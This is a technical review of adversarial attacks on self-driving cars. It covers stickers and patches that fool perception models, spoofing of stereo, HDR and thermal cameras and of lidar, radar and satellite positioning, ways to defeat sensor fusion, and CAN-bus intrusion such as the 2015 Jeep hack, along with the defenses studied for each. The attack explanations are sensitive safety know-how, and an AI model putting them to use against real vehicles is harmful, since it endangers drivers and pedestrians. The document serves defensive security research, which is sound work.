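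Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes attacks on a Tesla Model S, the only full-size car among these experiments. The researchers broke into the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and steered the car remotely by altering the commands that computer sent. Tesla has since fixed the flaw that let them in. In a separate test that needed no access to the car, they placed small stickers on the road at an intersection. The lane-recognition model mistook the stickers for a lane line, and the car headed into the oncoming lane.

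The car steered the wrong way in both attacks, but comparing the steering command with the vision software's output could have revealed only the first. A map showing which side of the road carried oncoming traffic could have revealed the second. The researchers recommended that the car learn to recognize when a lane leads into oncoming traffic, but they did not build or test a detector for either attack.

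## Does fooling the perception model change what the vehicle does?

When Tencent's researchers put stickers on the road, the lane-recognition model made a mistake and the car acted on it. A model's mistake does not always make the car do something wrong. That depends on the software that receives the model's output, the car's speed and its distance from the object.

### How an adversarial example works

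A perception model turns an image's pixel values into scores, such as a score for "stop sign" at one place in the image. An attacker who has the model, or a similar one, can use its gradients, as in the pixel attacks on the small robots, to lower that score until the model no longer detects the sign.

Small changes are enough because there are so many of them. Suppose a model multiplied each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 color image by 0.0001 or −0.0001 and added up the results to get a score. Moving every number two steps out of 255, each in the direction that lowers the score, would lower it by about 30. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and usually move the score by less than 0.1. Real networks are more complicated, but over small changes they behave enough like this sum to show the same effect.

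Such an attack is digital, so the attacker must be able to change the image after the camera records it. Someone who can alter only the scene has much less control. Printing shifts the colors, sunlight changes, and a patch that covers a few pixels at 40 meters covers thousands up close. Attackers compensate by searching for a compromise pattern that works on average across many simulated sizes, angles and lighting conditions.

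Simulations can misjudge how well that compromise works. *ALLUDE* (2026), which presents a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, warns that placing a patch a couple of pixels off can change its appearance drastically between frames. A patch that does not respond correctly to the scene's lighting may also fail in a realistic simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a camouflage pattern tested on a 1:18 scale model of a car succeeded 66–73% of the time, less often than in simulation, mainly because the simulated scenes did not match the real ones.

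Distance limits these attacks too. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes a road poster that makes a detector report an object that is not there. On recorded driving scenes, the poster worked best at 9 to 10 meters. At shorter distances the camera might not capture the whole poster, and at longer distances the poster covered too little of the image. A car moving at 30 miles an hour crosses that one-meter stretch in less than a tenth of a second.

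*Off the Rails* (2026) compares digital changes with patches on recorded driving data. Patches lowered one end-to-end planner's driving score by at most 3.3%, although digital changes substantially harmed its performance. Another planner was more vulnerable, and a patch raised its rate of dangerously short times to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. A high "attack success rate" does not necessarily mean more collisions. On one recorded drive, a patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate against one planner without changing its collision rate.

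Attackers can also use light. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign made a classifier label it as 80 km/h. It also describes patches that the camera can see only when headlights shine on them, so a daytime inspection of the sign could miss them.

### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

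Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors would make a car run the signs. They printed full-size altered signs, filmed them along a road at distances from 45 meters down to 4, and measured how often each of four detectors found the sign in nine distance bands. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates.

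The most effective attack caused a misdetection rate of 71.2%, but no attack made the car run the stop sign in ten trials at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour. Nguyen and colleagues cite this result as a main reason for their own closed-loop tests on hardware.

The 71.2% is misleading because it is an average over the nine distance bands, and in the five farthest bands that detector could not find an ordinary stop sign either.

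| Distance to the sign | Ordinary sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m (five bands) | 0% | 0–0.1% |

Averaged the same way, the detector's misdetection rate for an ordinary sign is 66.4%. Altering the sign raised that rate by only about five percentage points, and between 10 and 20 meters the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

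Tracking compensated for many of the remaining misses. A tracker keeps an object on its list until the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive frames, which is six in a setting the researchers took from Apollo. If a detector misses the sign in 60% of frames, and each miss is independent, the chance that it misses the sign in all six frames of a given run is about 4.7%. At a 10% miss rate, the chance is one in a million.

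For the attack to work, the tracker also has to lose the sign before the car must start braking. A car that brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs about 15 meters to stop from 30 miles an hour. Under another of the attacks, a detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 meters from it, so the car had detected the sign before it had to brake.

The absence of violations depends on some favorable assumptions. One is that the vehicle brakes at 6 meters per second squared, the hardest braking the researchers considered. At 3.4 meters per second squared, the stopping distance from 35 miles an hour grows from about 20 meters to 36. At that braking rate, one of the original attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. Deleting detections independently in each frame also helps the tracker, because neighboring frames look alike and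 real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames.

The result also does not hold for all objects or all attacks. An earlier attack that hides pedestrians caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. When the researchers redesigned the stop-sign attacks around the distances at which the car has to decide whether to stop, violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

### Tests on commercial cars

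Some of the same researchers later tested cars sold to the public. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) showed altered stop and speed limit signs to four car models from 2023 and 2024. These cars display the signs they recognize, so the researchers counted an attack as successful if the sign was missing from the display when the driver needed it.

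Researchers tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each. The attack succeeded every time in two combinations, both involving stop signs and the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar models.

The researchers found one possible reason in how the cars store the signs they detect. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four car models still kept it in memory a minute later, and they cleared it only after passing the place where it had stood. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

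An attack's success rate at each detection can differ greatly from its success rate overall. Suppose the camera has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance must work on all ten, so it succeeds overall only 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each chance needs to work only once, so it succeeds overall 65% of the time.

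Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the altered stop signs had it. The attacks may not have worked on most of the manufacturers' models, which the researchers could not inspect when they designed the patterns. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles an hour for safety, which gave the cameras far more chances to detect each sign than at normal speed.

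### How an error reaches the brakes

In their review of 121 papers, Zhang and colleagues use a diagram called a system error propagation graph to work out whether an attack can affect the vehicle. Each node is an attack, an error in part of the driving system, or a physical result such as braking. Each link has a condition that must hold before one node can lead to the next.

The nodes also have attributes that determine whether an error survives. Precision is how exactly the attacker controls the error, continuity is how reliably it persists from frame to frame, and distance is how far its effect is from the vehicle. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise it to high by filling the gaps. Hard braking requires an error close to the vehicle.

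One graph covers the false lidar object described earlier, in this case a vehicle. If the lidar's evidence outweighs the camera's, the false vehicle could make the car brake in two ways. The direct way is for the detector to report a vehicle immediately ahead. This is difficult because the attacker has to imitate the dense set of points that a real vehicle would produce at that distance.

The indirect way starts with a false vehicle that appears farther away and persists over several frames as it moves. The tracker, which protected the car from missed stop signs, now helps the attacker by building up a history of the false vehicle's motion. Prediction extends that motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes hard to avoid a collision, even though the false vehicle first appeared at a distance.

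Closed-loop simulations support the later steps of this path. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) covers cars that share perception data with each other, where an attacker can slightly shift the reported position of another vehicle. The false positions caused needless braking on 9 of 12 simulated roads and slowed the car by an average of 11.7 km/h. In a second scenario, they made a stopped vehicle appear outside the lane, which delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases. The paper's own detector caught the attack in all 22 runs.

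The review's general findings help explain why so many attacks fool the model but don't change how the vehicle drives. Weather, sensor noise and the attacker's ignorance of the victim's software all make attacks less precise. Their effects are also hard to sustain, and one earlier study found it much harder to maintain a prediction error over six frames than to cause it in one. Nearby objects affect the vehicle most, but they fill more of the sensor data, so they are harder to fake or hide.

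Other errors matter only in particular scenarios. A late detection, for example, might cause a crash only if another vehicle is approaching at that moment. The software can also use different methods in different scenes. Apollo uses its neural network to predict trajectories only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings, so an attack on that network would have little effect in other scenes.

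The graphs are a tool for reasoning and do not give probabilities. Two experts drew each graph by hand and then settled their differences. Fifteen outside researchers each reviewed a graph of a paper they had written or knew well. Most thought the graph was accurate, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty. The review leaves out end-to-end driving, in which there may be no separate tracker to absorb or amplify a mistake.

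### End-to-end models in closed-loop tests

Persistence still seems to matter for end-to-end models. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model that also describes the scene in words. In simulation, pedestrians near an intersection wore shirts with a picture of a red flower, altered so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. With one pedestrian standing still, the model reported a stop sign an average of 18.2 times per run, compared with 10.1 when the shirt was plain. However, the car did not stop for the false sign in any of ten runs.

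When two pedestrians each wore half of the adversarially altered flower picture and walked alongside the car, it stopped in 5 of 10 runs. It never stopped when they stood still, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). The evidence that the adversarial alteration mattered is much weaker. The car also stopped in 3 of 10 runs with the unaltered flower and once with plain shirts, and with so few runs, neither result differs reliably from 5 out of 10.

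An attack that adapts to the car can last much longer. *Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a vehicle that drove ahead of the victim and showed changing pictures on a screen. The victim ended up at a destination the attacker had chosen on 34 of 39 routes, and the attack succeeded on the same number of routes against a second end-to-end model. The researchers also tried it on small physical cars indoors.

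The diverted car braked hard less often on average than an unattacked car sent along the same routes, and it reversed its steering about as often. A monitor that looks for erratic driving would therefore have had little to detect. Comparing the car's position with its planned route would have revealed a missed turn, but cars also miss turns because of traffic or closed roads.

Heavy rain blurred the screen and a low sun changed its apparent colors, so this attack fell short in 3 of the 14 conditions tested. But poor visibility can also make an attack more effective. In simulations described in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the combination of an altered stop sign and sun glare kept the car from consistently detecting the sign at the distances where it needed to.

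Some newer driving models also explain their decisions. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two of these, NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, by introducing errors such as scrambled words into their text input. In closed-loop simulation, this changed the car's path in up to 72% of cases. The stated reasoning and the path were only weakly correlated. Sometimes the path changed a lot while the reasoning hardly changed, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would miss those cases. Simple rules that filter the text removed much of the problem, so a model-level defense works well against this attack.

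### A detector for end-to-end driving

Sahu and colleagues measured how much three camera attacks worsened driving before testing their detector, AD². One attack blurred the images, one added false objects to them, and one imitated electromagnetic interference. They tested two end-to-end models on a simulated 1,130-meter route. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

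Blurring every frame cut one model's score from 100 to 0.13 and the other's from 74.24 to 1.47, even though the attack left the other sensors alone. Blurring about two frames a second still cut the first model's score to 36. The other two attacks had less consistent effects. With no attack, the second model drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 under some interference. The scores appear to come from single runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

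AD² reduces each camera image to 64 numbers, then compares the images across cameras and with the previous frame. It labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. It does not need access to the driving model's internal values, and it takes 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

On 4,450 test samples from a different route, AD² labeled every sample correctly, while the best of the older detectors got 98.1% right. But the test used the same simulator and the same three attacks as the training. The researchers also tried a method that had learned only what normal images look like. It partly separated the blurred images from normal driving but could not distinguish the other two attacks. AD² may therefore have learned to recognize these particular attacks more than inconsistency in general.

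The results also don't rule out frequent false alarms. There were none in 1,780 normal samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

The researchers assumed that the attacker does not know about the detector, AD². They also did not connect the detector to the driving models, so they did not test whether its alarms would come early enough to prevent a crash. They suggest that an alarm could switch the car to a simpler controller that parks safely.

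### Which perception attacks a model-level defense can detect

A model-level defense might work when the attack leaves something in the data that a normal scene would not contain. Examples include the attacks on AD², corrupted text, most adversarial patches, and the pictures on the screen in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

The unaltered flower on the pedestrians' shirts contains no adversarial pattern. It is a real object that looks the same to every camera and changes naturally from frame to frame, so a check like AD²'s would detect no inconsistency. The lane lines that Nguyen and colleagues projected onto the floor pose the same problem. A better-trained model might learn to ignore the flower, but detecting the mistake requires other evidence, such as a map that shows where the stop signs are. In Zhang and colleagues' graphs, a hidden traffic sign leads to a violation only if the car also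 lacks map data.

Small errors in another vehicle's estimated position are also hard to detect from a single frame, because ordinary detectors make similar errors. The errors become suspicious when they persist in one direction or when the estimated position conflicts with data from another sensor.

A defense that uses only the perception model's data also cannot distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. Missing a stop sign at 30 meters is harmless if the car detects the sign at 20 meters and can stop in 15, but dangerous if the car needs 36 meters to stop. To distinguish these cases, a monitor needs the car's speed, its braking ability and the tracker's list of objects as well as the image.

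## What happens when the sensor itself is deceived?

A deceived sensor gives the driving model false data, which the model may interpret correctly, whereas an altered stop sign makes it misinterpret accurate data. If a depth camera reports a solid surface five meters ahead, braking is the correct response to that report. Training the model to ignore such reports would be dangerous, because most of them are true.

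Some attackers forge a signal, such as a laser pulse or a satellite transmission. Others exploit the processing a sensor does before it outputs anything. Modern cameras do a lot of this processing, and several studies published in 2026 found weaknesses in it. The raw measurements that might have revealed the attack never leave the sensor, so the driving model receives only the finished image or distance.

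### Stereo cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Its software finds the same point in both images, measures how far the point shifts from one image to the other, and converts that shift into a distance:

distance = focal length × lens separation ÷ shift

In a stereo camera with a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimeters apart, a point 10 meters away shifts by 8.4 pixels between the two images. On a surface with a repeating pattern, many points look alike, so the software may match the wrong pair. If the measured shift is 4 pixels too small, the software places the point at 19 meters, and if it is 4 pixels too large, at 6.8 meters.

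*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) used simple repeating patterns to control the errors stereo cameras make when estimating depth. With one commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters nearer. Deep learning models that estimate depth from the same pairs of images had a similar weakness. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

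Half a second is short for an attack of this type. *RACF* (2026) tested a patch that disrupted the camera's detections on a small robot vehicle. The attack succeeded half the time when it lasted half a second, 90% of the time at one second, and every time at three seconds. The comparison is only rough because *RACF* measured a different attack on a different vehicle.

In the driving test described in the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of another vehicle, which made part of that vehicle appear closer than it was. Striped fences and other regular structures can cause the same error without an attacker, so an alarm for this error would not show that anyone had meant harm.

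Existing defenses failed against the attack. The defense proposed alongside it uses similarity scores, which measure how well each possible match fits. If several matches fit about equally well, the distance is unreliable and the software can suppress it. The finished depth map gives a single distance for each point and omits the rejected matches, so a detector that uses only the map has much less information.

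A stereo camera needs the images from both lenses to measure distance, so having a second lens does not protect it when the other is tampered with. In a bench test, *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) put a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and a clean cover over the other. The camera had previously measured the distance to one region almost correctly, but it now reported a dense false surface there, much nearer to the camera.

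### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras take several pictures in quick succession, with short exposures for the bright parts of a scene and long ones for the dark parts, then merge them into one frame. This technique, high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, works only if the lighting stays about the same between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disrupted it with pulsed light, without access to the camera. Because the lighting changed between exposures, the merged frame could come out too dark, too bright, or with an important part obscured.

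The first experiment tested seven cameras on a bench, comparing pulsed light with two controls: steady light of the same measured brightness and randomly timed flashes. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames under pulsed light were at least 80% darker than under steady light, and about a quarter were at least 80% darker than under random flashes. On a home security camera, about a third were at least 80% darker than under either control. That camera also switched on its automatic response to darkness in all ten trials with pulsed light and in none of the 20 control trials.

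Images from the other cameras mostly brightened or lost contrast in one area. One of the seven cameras does not merge exposures, yet 27–30% of its frames lost at least half their brightness. Strong flashing light therefore explains some of the effect, although few of that camera's frames lost 80% or more of their brightness.

The researchers then pointed the light at a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car. In 23% of the frames, a traffic cone lost more than half its brightness, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. But the typical frame became 87% brighter overall, so a monitor that checked only for dark frames would have missed the problem. A pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter too, with glare nearby.

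OpenPilot normally displayed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object was in the way. During the attack it displayed neither. This is worrying, but the researchers could not observe what the software had detected, and because the car was parked, the test could not show whether a moving car would have hit the cone. The attack also needs fairly dark surroundings. In simulated daylight, it changed the image's brightness by less than about 8% even at close range.

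A defense inside the camera can compare the exposures before merging them and discard any that does not match the others. A software prototype found the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night scenes without rejecting any clean ones, and it reduced the typical error in brightness from 60% to 13%. These tests corrupted only the longest of three exposures, which is an easy case. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per frame, a delay of more than three frames at 30 frames a second. An ordinary lighting change, such as a car entering a tunnel, might also trigger the defense.

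### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera records heat instead of visible light, so it can reveal a pedestrian in darkness or fog. Its raw image may have 16,384 levels of intensity, but the image that reaches the detector usually has 256, so the camera's software has to discard some temperature differences. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that a very hot object in view can disrupt this step, leaving cooler objects with so little contrast that a pedestrian fades into the background.

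Researchers mounted three thermal cameras on a car and drove it at 40 km/h toward a pedestrian standing beside a heat source. The three detectors they tested missed the pedestrian every time with one camera, 93–100% of the time with another, and 43–78% of the time with the third, which uses a different method to adjust contrast.

Calibration creates another weakness. Thermal cameras correct for drift in individual pixels every few minutes, and a hot object that stays in view can leave its outline in the correction. The outline appears in later images, sometimes minutes after the object has gone. At 40 km/h, detectors reported these outlines as obstacles at least 91.8% of the time with the most susceptible camera and at least 55.1% of the time with the least susceptible one.

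By then, a search of the surroundings for a heat source would find nothing. The false obstacle should still be distinguishable from a real one, because it is fixed to particular pixels and so stays in place in the image while the rest of the scene moves. A detector that examines each frame separately cannot use that difference.

The researchers also changed the cameras' processing to ignore sudden spikes of heat when adjusting contrast and to pause the correction of any pixel whose value kept rising. The attack had cut the detectors' accuracy by 50% on a standard score, and the first change reduced that loss to 4%. In the researchers' own outdoor tests, the defenses removed all the false obstacles. These results are strong, but they come from controlled tests with a fairly simple heat source. The tests measured what the detectors reported, not whether a car would have braked.

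### Lidar, from early sensors to newer ones

A lidar measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing its return. Light travels to the object and back, so each 100 nanoseconds of delay corresponds to 15 meters of distance. An attacker who can predict when the lidar will fire can time a false pulse to make the lidar record a point at a chosen distance. Enough of these points in the right arrangement can look like a car.

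Early experiments attacked lidars whose predictable pulse timing made them easier to deceive. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine lidar models. None of the three first-generation models randomizes its pulse timing, while five of the six newer ones do. If the attacker's guess about the timing can be wrong by 100 nanoseconds, the false points scatter over 15 meters, about three times the length of a car, and no longer form a recognizable object. Another protection is pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar gives its pulses a distinctive form and discards returns that lack it.

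These changes have made it much harder to create a convincing false object. Zhang and colleagues judge that placing one within five meters of a car, close enough to cause hard braking, remains difficult against modern lidars and robust detectors. They also doubt that a real laser could reliably reproduce the carefully arranged points that many papers tested only in simulation. If the car is moving, the attacker must also keep the laser aimed.

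The new protections are incomplete, since Zhang and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded against next-generation sensors. Random timing also does less to stop an attacker from hiding an object than from creating a false car, which requires points to land in particular places. Drowning out the genuine returns may be enough to hide a real car.

Neither protection helps against a mirror. A pulse that bounces off a mirror, hits another object and returns by the same route is still the lidar's own pulse, so its timing and fingerprint are correct. The lidar calculates the object's position as if the pulse had traveled in a straight line, which places the object behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested mirrors outdoors against an experimental vehicle running Autoware.

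Every mirror arrangement tested caused some perception failure, and the detector reported a nonexistent vehicle with up to 74% confidence, according to the project's *Research Summary*. The effect occurred only at distances of 3 to 8 meters. A car at 30 miles an hour covers those 5 meters in less than 0.4 seconds, so the result is more relevant to parking lots and slow traffic than to open roads.

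### Radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors

Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and emergency braking systems often depend on it. Zhang and colleagues describe radar spoofers that create false objects, hide real ones or change where they appear to be, sometimes without knowing the radar's waveform in advance. Most of the evidence comes from tests of radar alone. In Zhang and colleagues' graphs, the forged signals affect braking only if the vehicle has no other sensor to contradict the radar. Radars can randomly vary the frequencies they transmit to make forgery harder, much as newer lidars vary their timing.

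Satellite signals are so weak at ground level that a nearby transmitter can overpower them with false ones. If it does this gradually, the reported position moves away from the true one without a sudden jump. This spoofing is usually accurate only to within meters, and most self-driving cars combine satellite positioning with motion sensors and lidar, so the false position is often corrected or ignored.

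Zhang and colleagues summarize an attack by Shen and colleagues that got past this protection. It exploited moments when the other sensors' readings were unusually uncertain, which gave the satellite signal more influence. In tests on recorded driving data, the estimated position drifted far enough to take the car off the road. These tests were not closed-loop, so they are weaker evidence than a road test.

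Motion sensors contain tiny structures that vibrate at particular frequencies, and sound at one of those frequencies can make a stationary sensor report movement. Shamsi and colleagues used a pulsed laser to produce similar vibrations in gyroscopes, which measure rotation, but only on a laboratory bench. Some drones carry several motion sensors that resonate at different frequencies. A sound that disturbs one should leave the others mostly unaffected, so a disagreement between their readings reveals the interference.

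### When sensor fusion outvotes a false sensor

Sensor fusion, the usual first defense against a false reading, assumes that at least one sensor is providing reliable information at any moment, as Guesmi and Shafique put it. This is reasonable for fog or a dirty lens, which rarely affect every sensor equally, but less reasonable for an attack, because the attacker can choose which sensor to target and when.

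The simplest form of sensor fusion is a vote. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, describes one in The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026). If the camera and the radar agree, the system follows them, and if they disagree, it uses the lidar's reading to break the tie. Suppose each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then wrong about 0.03% of the time. If an attacker makes one sensor wrong all the time, the majority is wrong whenever either of the other two is wrong, which is about 2% of the time. The car is still usually right, but errors are almost 70 times as common.

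Voting works only for things that all of the sensors can detect. Domeke and colleagues note that if pulsed light disrupts the camera, radar and lidar might still detect a pedestrian but may not recover the lane markings or the text on a sign.

Experiments with lidar show that sensor fusion can work well but can also fail. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* found that earlier lidar spoofing attacks, which had fooled systems that used lidar alone, could not disrupt systems that combined it with a camera. The false car appeared in the lidar data, but the camera showed an empty road.

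The same paper then introduced an attack that keeps the two sensors consistent. A camera can show a car's direction but judges distance poorly. If the false lidar points lie in the same direction as a real car, the camera appears to confirm them, and the system may place the car at the wrong distance. Gupta and Passerone report that the attack was tested on three lidar-only systems and five that used different forms of camera-lidar fusion. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the attack compromised both types and also got past three specialized defenses.

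### When one false sensor dominates

Many fusion systems average their sensors' estimates instead of voting, and give more weight to the more precise sensors. Suppose a camera estimates that a car is 30 meters away, with a typical error of 3 meters, while a lidar puts it at 20 meters, with a typical error of 10 centimeters. The standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its error, so the lidar counts 900 times as much as the camera. The combined estimate is 20.01 meters, so if the lidar reading is false, fusion passes it on almost unchanged.

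A check before the system merged the two numbers could have raised an alarm, because the 10-meter gap is more than three times the typical difference these errors would produce. After merging, only one number remains, and it looks precise. Systems that reject outliers before merging data have an advantage here, unless the attacker keeps the false reading within the normal range.

The weights can also change with conditions. At night, a fusion system may rely more on the thermal camera because the visible-light camera records little. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of heat-based attacks, warns that a false thermal detection can then dominate the result. In the thermal-camera experiments, adding a visible-light camera gave little protection. The attack reduced the accuracy of two fusion models by 45%, compared with 50% for detectors that used only the thermal image.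 Those fusion models combine the images inside a neural network, so there may be no separate detections from each camera to compare.

A corrupted sensor can also keep its usual weight because nothing marks it as faulty. Domeke and colleagues note that a damaged camera frame may still arrive on time and in the correct format, so a system that checks only for missing or malformed frames would accept it.

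A single attack could corrupt two sensors that appear independent. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack by Li and colleagues that sends false signals to a car's satellite receiver to distort its lidar data. The car uses its estimated motion to correct each lidar scan for the distance traveled during the scan, so an error in position can shift the lidar's points. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical, because the attacker would need to know what the victim's lidar was recording.

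An attacker might also deceive two sensors separately. Khan and colleagues simulated combined infrared and lidar spoofing to demonstrate a weakness in the fusion rule, and argue that attackers can exploit the redundancy that is supposed to keep the car safe. The simulation does not show how hard it would be to deceive both sensors at the same moment on a real road.

Researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks in Zhang and colleagues' review against fusion, so it is hard to say how well fusion protects a car in practice. Success rates for the other 55 probably overstate the danger to a car with good fusion. But attacks designed with fusion in mind have done much better than older ones, so a low success rate for an attack that ignored fusion is little reassurance.

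### What a sensor can detect without help

A sensor can detect a deception on its own only if the attack leaves a trace in its raw measurements. A forged laser pulse may have the wrong timing, and a flash of light makes one exposure differ from the next, but a mirror leaves no such trace in an individual pulse.

| Deception | Evidence inside the sensor | Evidence from a second source |
|---|---|---|
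| Repeating pattern in front of a stereo camera | Several matches that fit about equally well | Distance from lidar or radar |
| Light that changes between exposures | Exposures that disagree | Lidar or radar, for solid objects only |
| Heat source near a pedestrian | A spike in the raw heat data | Lidar, or an ordinary camera in good light |
| Forged lidar pulse | Wrong timing or a missing fingerprint | Camera, unless a real object lies in the same direction |
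| Mirror | None in the pulse itself | A map, or a view from another position |
| Forged satellite signal | Disagreement between several receivers | Motion sensors, or lidar matched to a map |
| Sound aimed at a motion sensor | Disagreement between sensors with different resonances | Wheel speed |

A second source has limits too. Heavy rain and fog weaken lidar, and radar lacks the resolution to show fine detail, so either could be least useful in the conditions where a thermal camera is most needed. *RACF* compares the camera's measurement of the distance to an obstacle with the distance to the nearest cluster of lidar points. This works well if both sensors are measuring the same object, but if the cluster belongs to something else, the distances will differ even though neither sensor is wrong. Comparisons with the vehicle's own motion or with data from other vehicles can help in some of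 these cases.

Checks inside the sensor act before the false data spread, and they do not depend on a second sensor having a clear view. But carmakers often cannot add them. Commercial cameras do not output their separate exposures, so Domeke and colleagues had to test their defense on a camera pipeline they had written themselves. To get this protection, a carmaker would need the camera's manufacturer to build it in, or at least to have the camera signal when the exposures disagree.

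## What can an intruder on the in-vehicle network do that the driving model cannot see?

An intruder on the in-vehicle network can tamper with the driving model's inputs and commands without deceiving a sensor. For example, the intruder can replace a correct speed measurement on its way from a wheel sensor to the model, or a correct braking command on its way from the model to the brakes. These messages commonly travel over a CAN bus, which has no built-in way to confirm who sent them.

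### How a CAN bus works

Bosch released CAN in 1986, when cars had gained so many ECUs that running separate wires between them was becoming unmanageable. On a CAN bus, the ECUs share two wires, and the voltage between the wires represents one binary digit at a time. Every ECU on the bus receives every message and uses the ones it needs.

A classic CAN message carries up to 8 bytes of data, such as a wheel speed, and an identifier that indicates the kind of data and sets the message's priority. If two ECUs start sending at the same moment, each sends its identifier one digit at a time while monitoring the wires, where a 0 overrides a 1. Suppose a brake message has the identifier 0010 and a radio message has 0100 (real identifiers are longer). Both ECUs send a 0 first. The brake ECU then sends another 0 while the radio sends a 1, so the wires carry a 0. The radio detects the difference and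 waits, and the brake message continues without interruption.

The message has no sender field. Each identifier normally belongs to one ECU, but the protocol does not enforce this, so any ECU on the bus can send a message with the brake ECU's identifier. This design was reasonable when a car's internal network had no outside connection.

CAN also requires an ECU whose transmissions repeatedly cause errors to disconnect itself, so that one faulty unit does not block the bus for the others. Attackers can abuse this rule by causing errors in a healthy ECU's messages until that ECU disconnects.

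### From physical access to remote control

*Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), an early study from the University of Washington, showed that an intruder with access to a car's internal network could control functions such as the engine and brakes. Critics objected that someone who can already reach a car's wiring has simpler ways to sabotage it.

Many of the same researchers answered this objection a year later. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues (2011) broke into a car through mechanics' tools, the CD player, Bluetooth and the cellular connection. The wireless routes let them control the vehicle from a long distance.

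*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes the best-known demonstration, in which the researchers remotely took control of some functions of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They entered through the radio, which connected to two of the car's CAN buses. According to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, an attacker could reach the car from anywhere on the cellular carrier's national network. At 5 to 10 miles an hour, the researchers could shut down the engine, disable the brakes and affect the steering. At any speed, they could operate the door locks and turn signals and change the engine-speed display.

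NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, describes the response in *Software security vulnerability* (2015). The cellular carrier blocked the long-range route on July 22, 2015, and Fiat Chrysler filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles the next day. The software update took much longer to reach the vehicles. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) lists 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles (98.6%) as repaired by July 2017.

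The Jeep's driver could notice that the brakes had stopped working, but a driverless robotaxi has to detect the failure itself.

### Two ways around the driving model

An intruder can bypass the model by giving the driving software false readings. A classic CAN bus mainly carries data about the car itself, such as its speed and steering angle. The false readings are unlikely to be camera images, because the bus carries at most a million bits a second and even a small color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 1.2 million bits.

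False data of this kind can still be dangerous. Suppose a car is moving at 15 meters per second, but false messages report 10. If the car brakes at 6 meters per second squared, it needs 18.8 meters to stop. A planner that relies on the false speed would calculate only 8.3 meters, so it could start braking about 10 meters too late.

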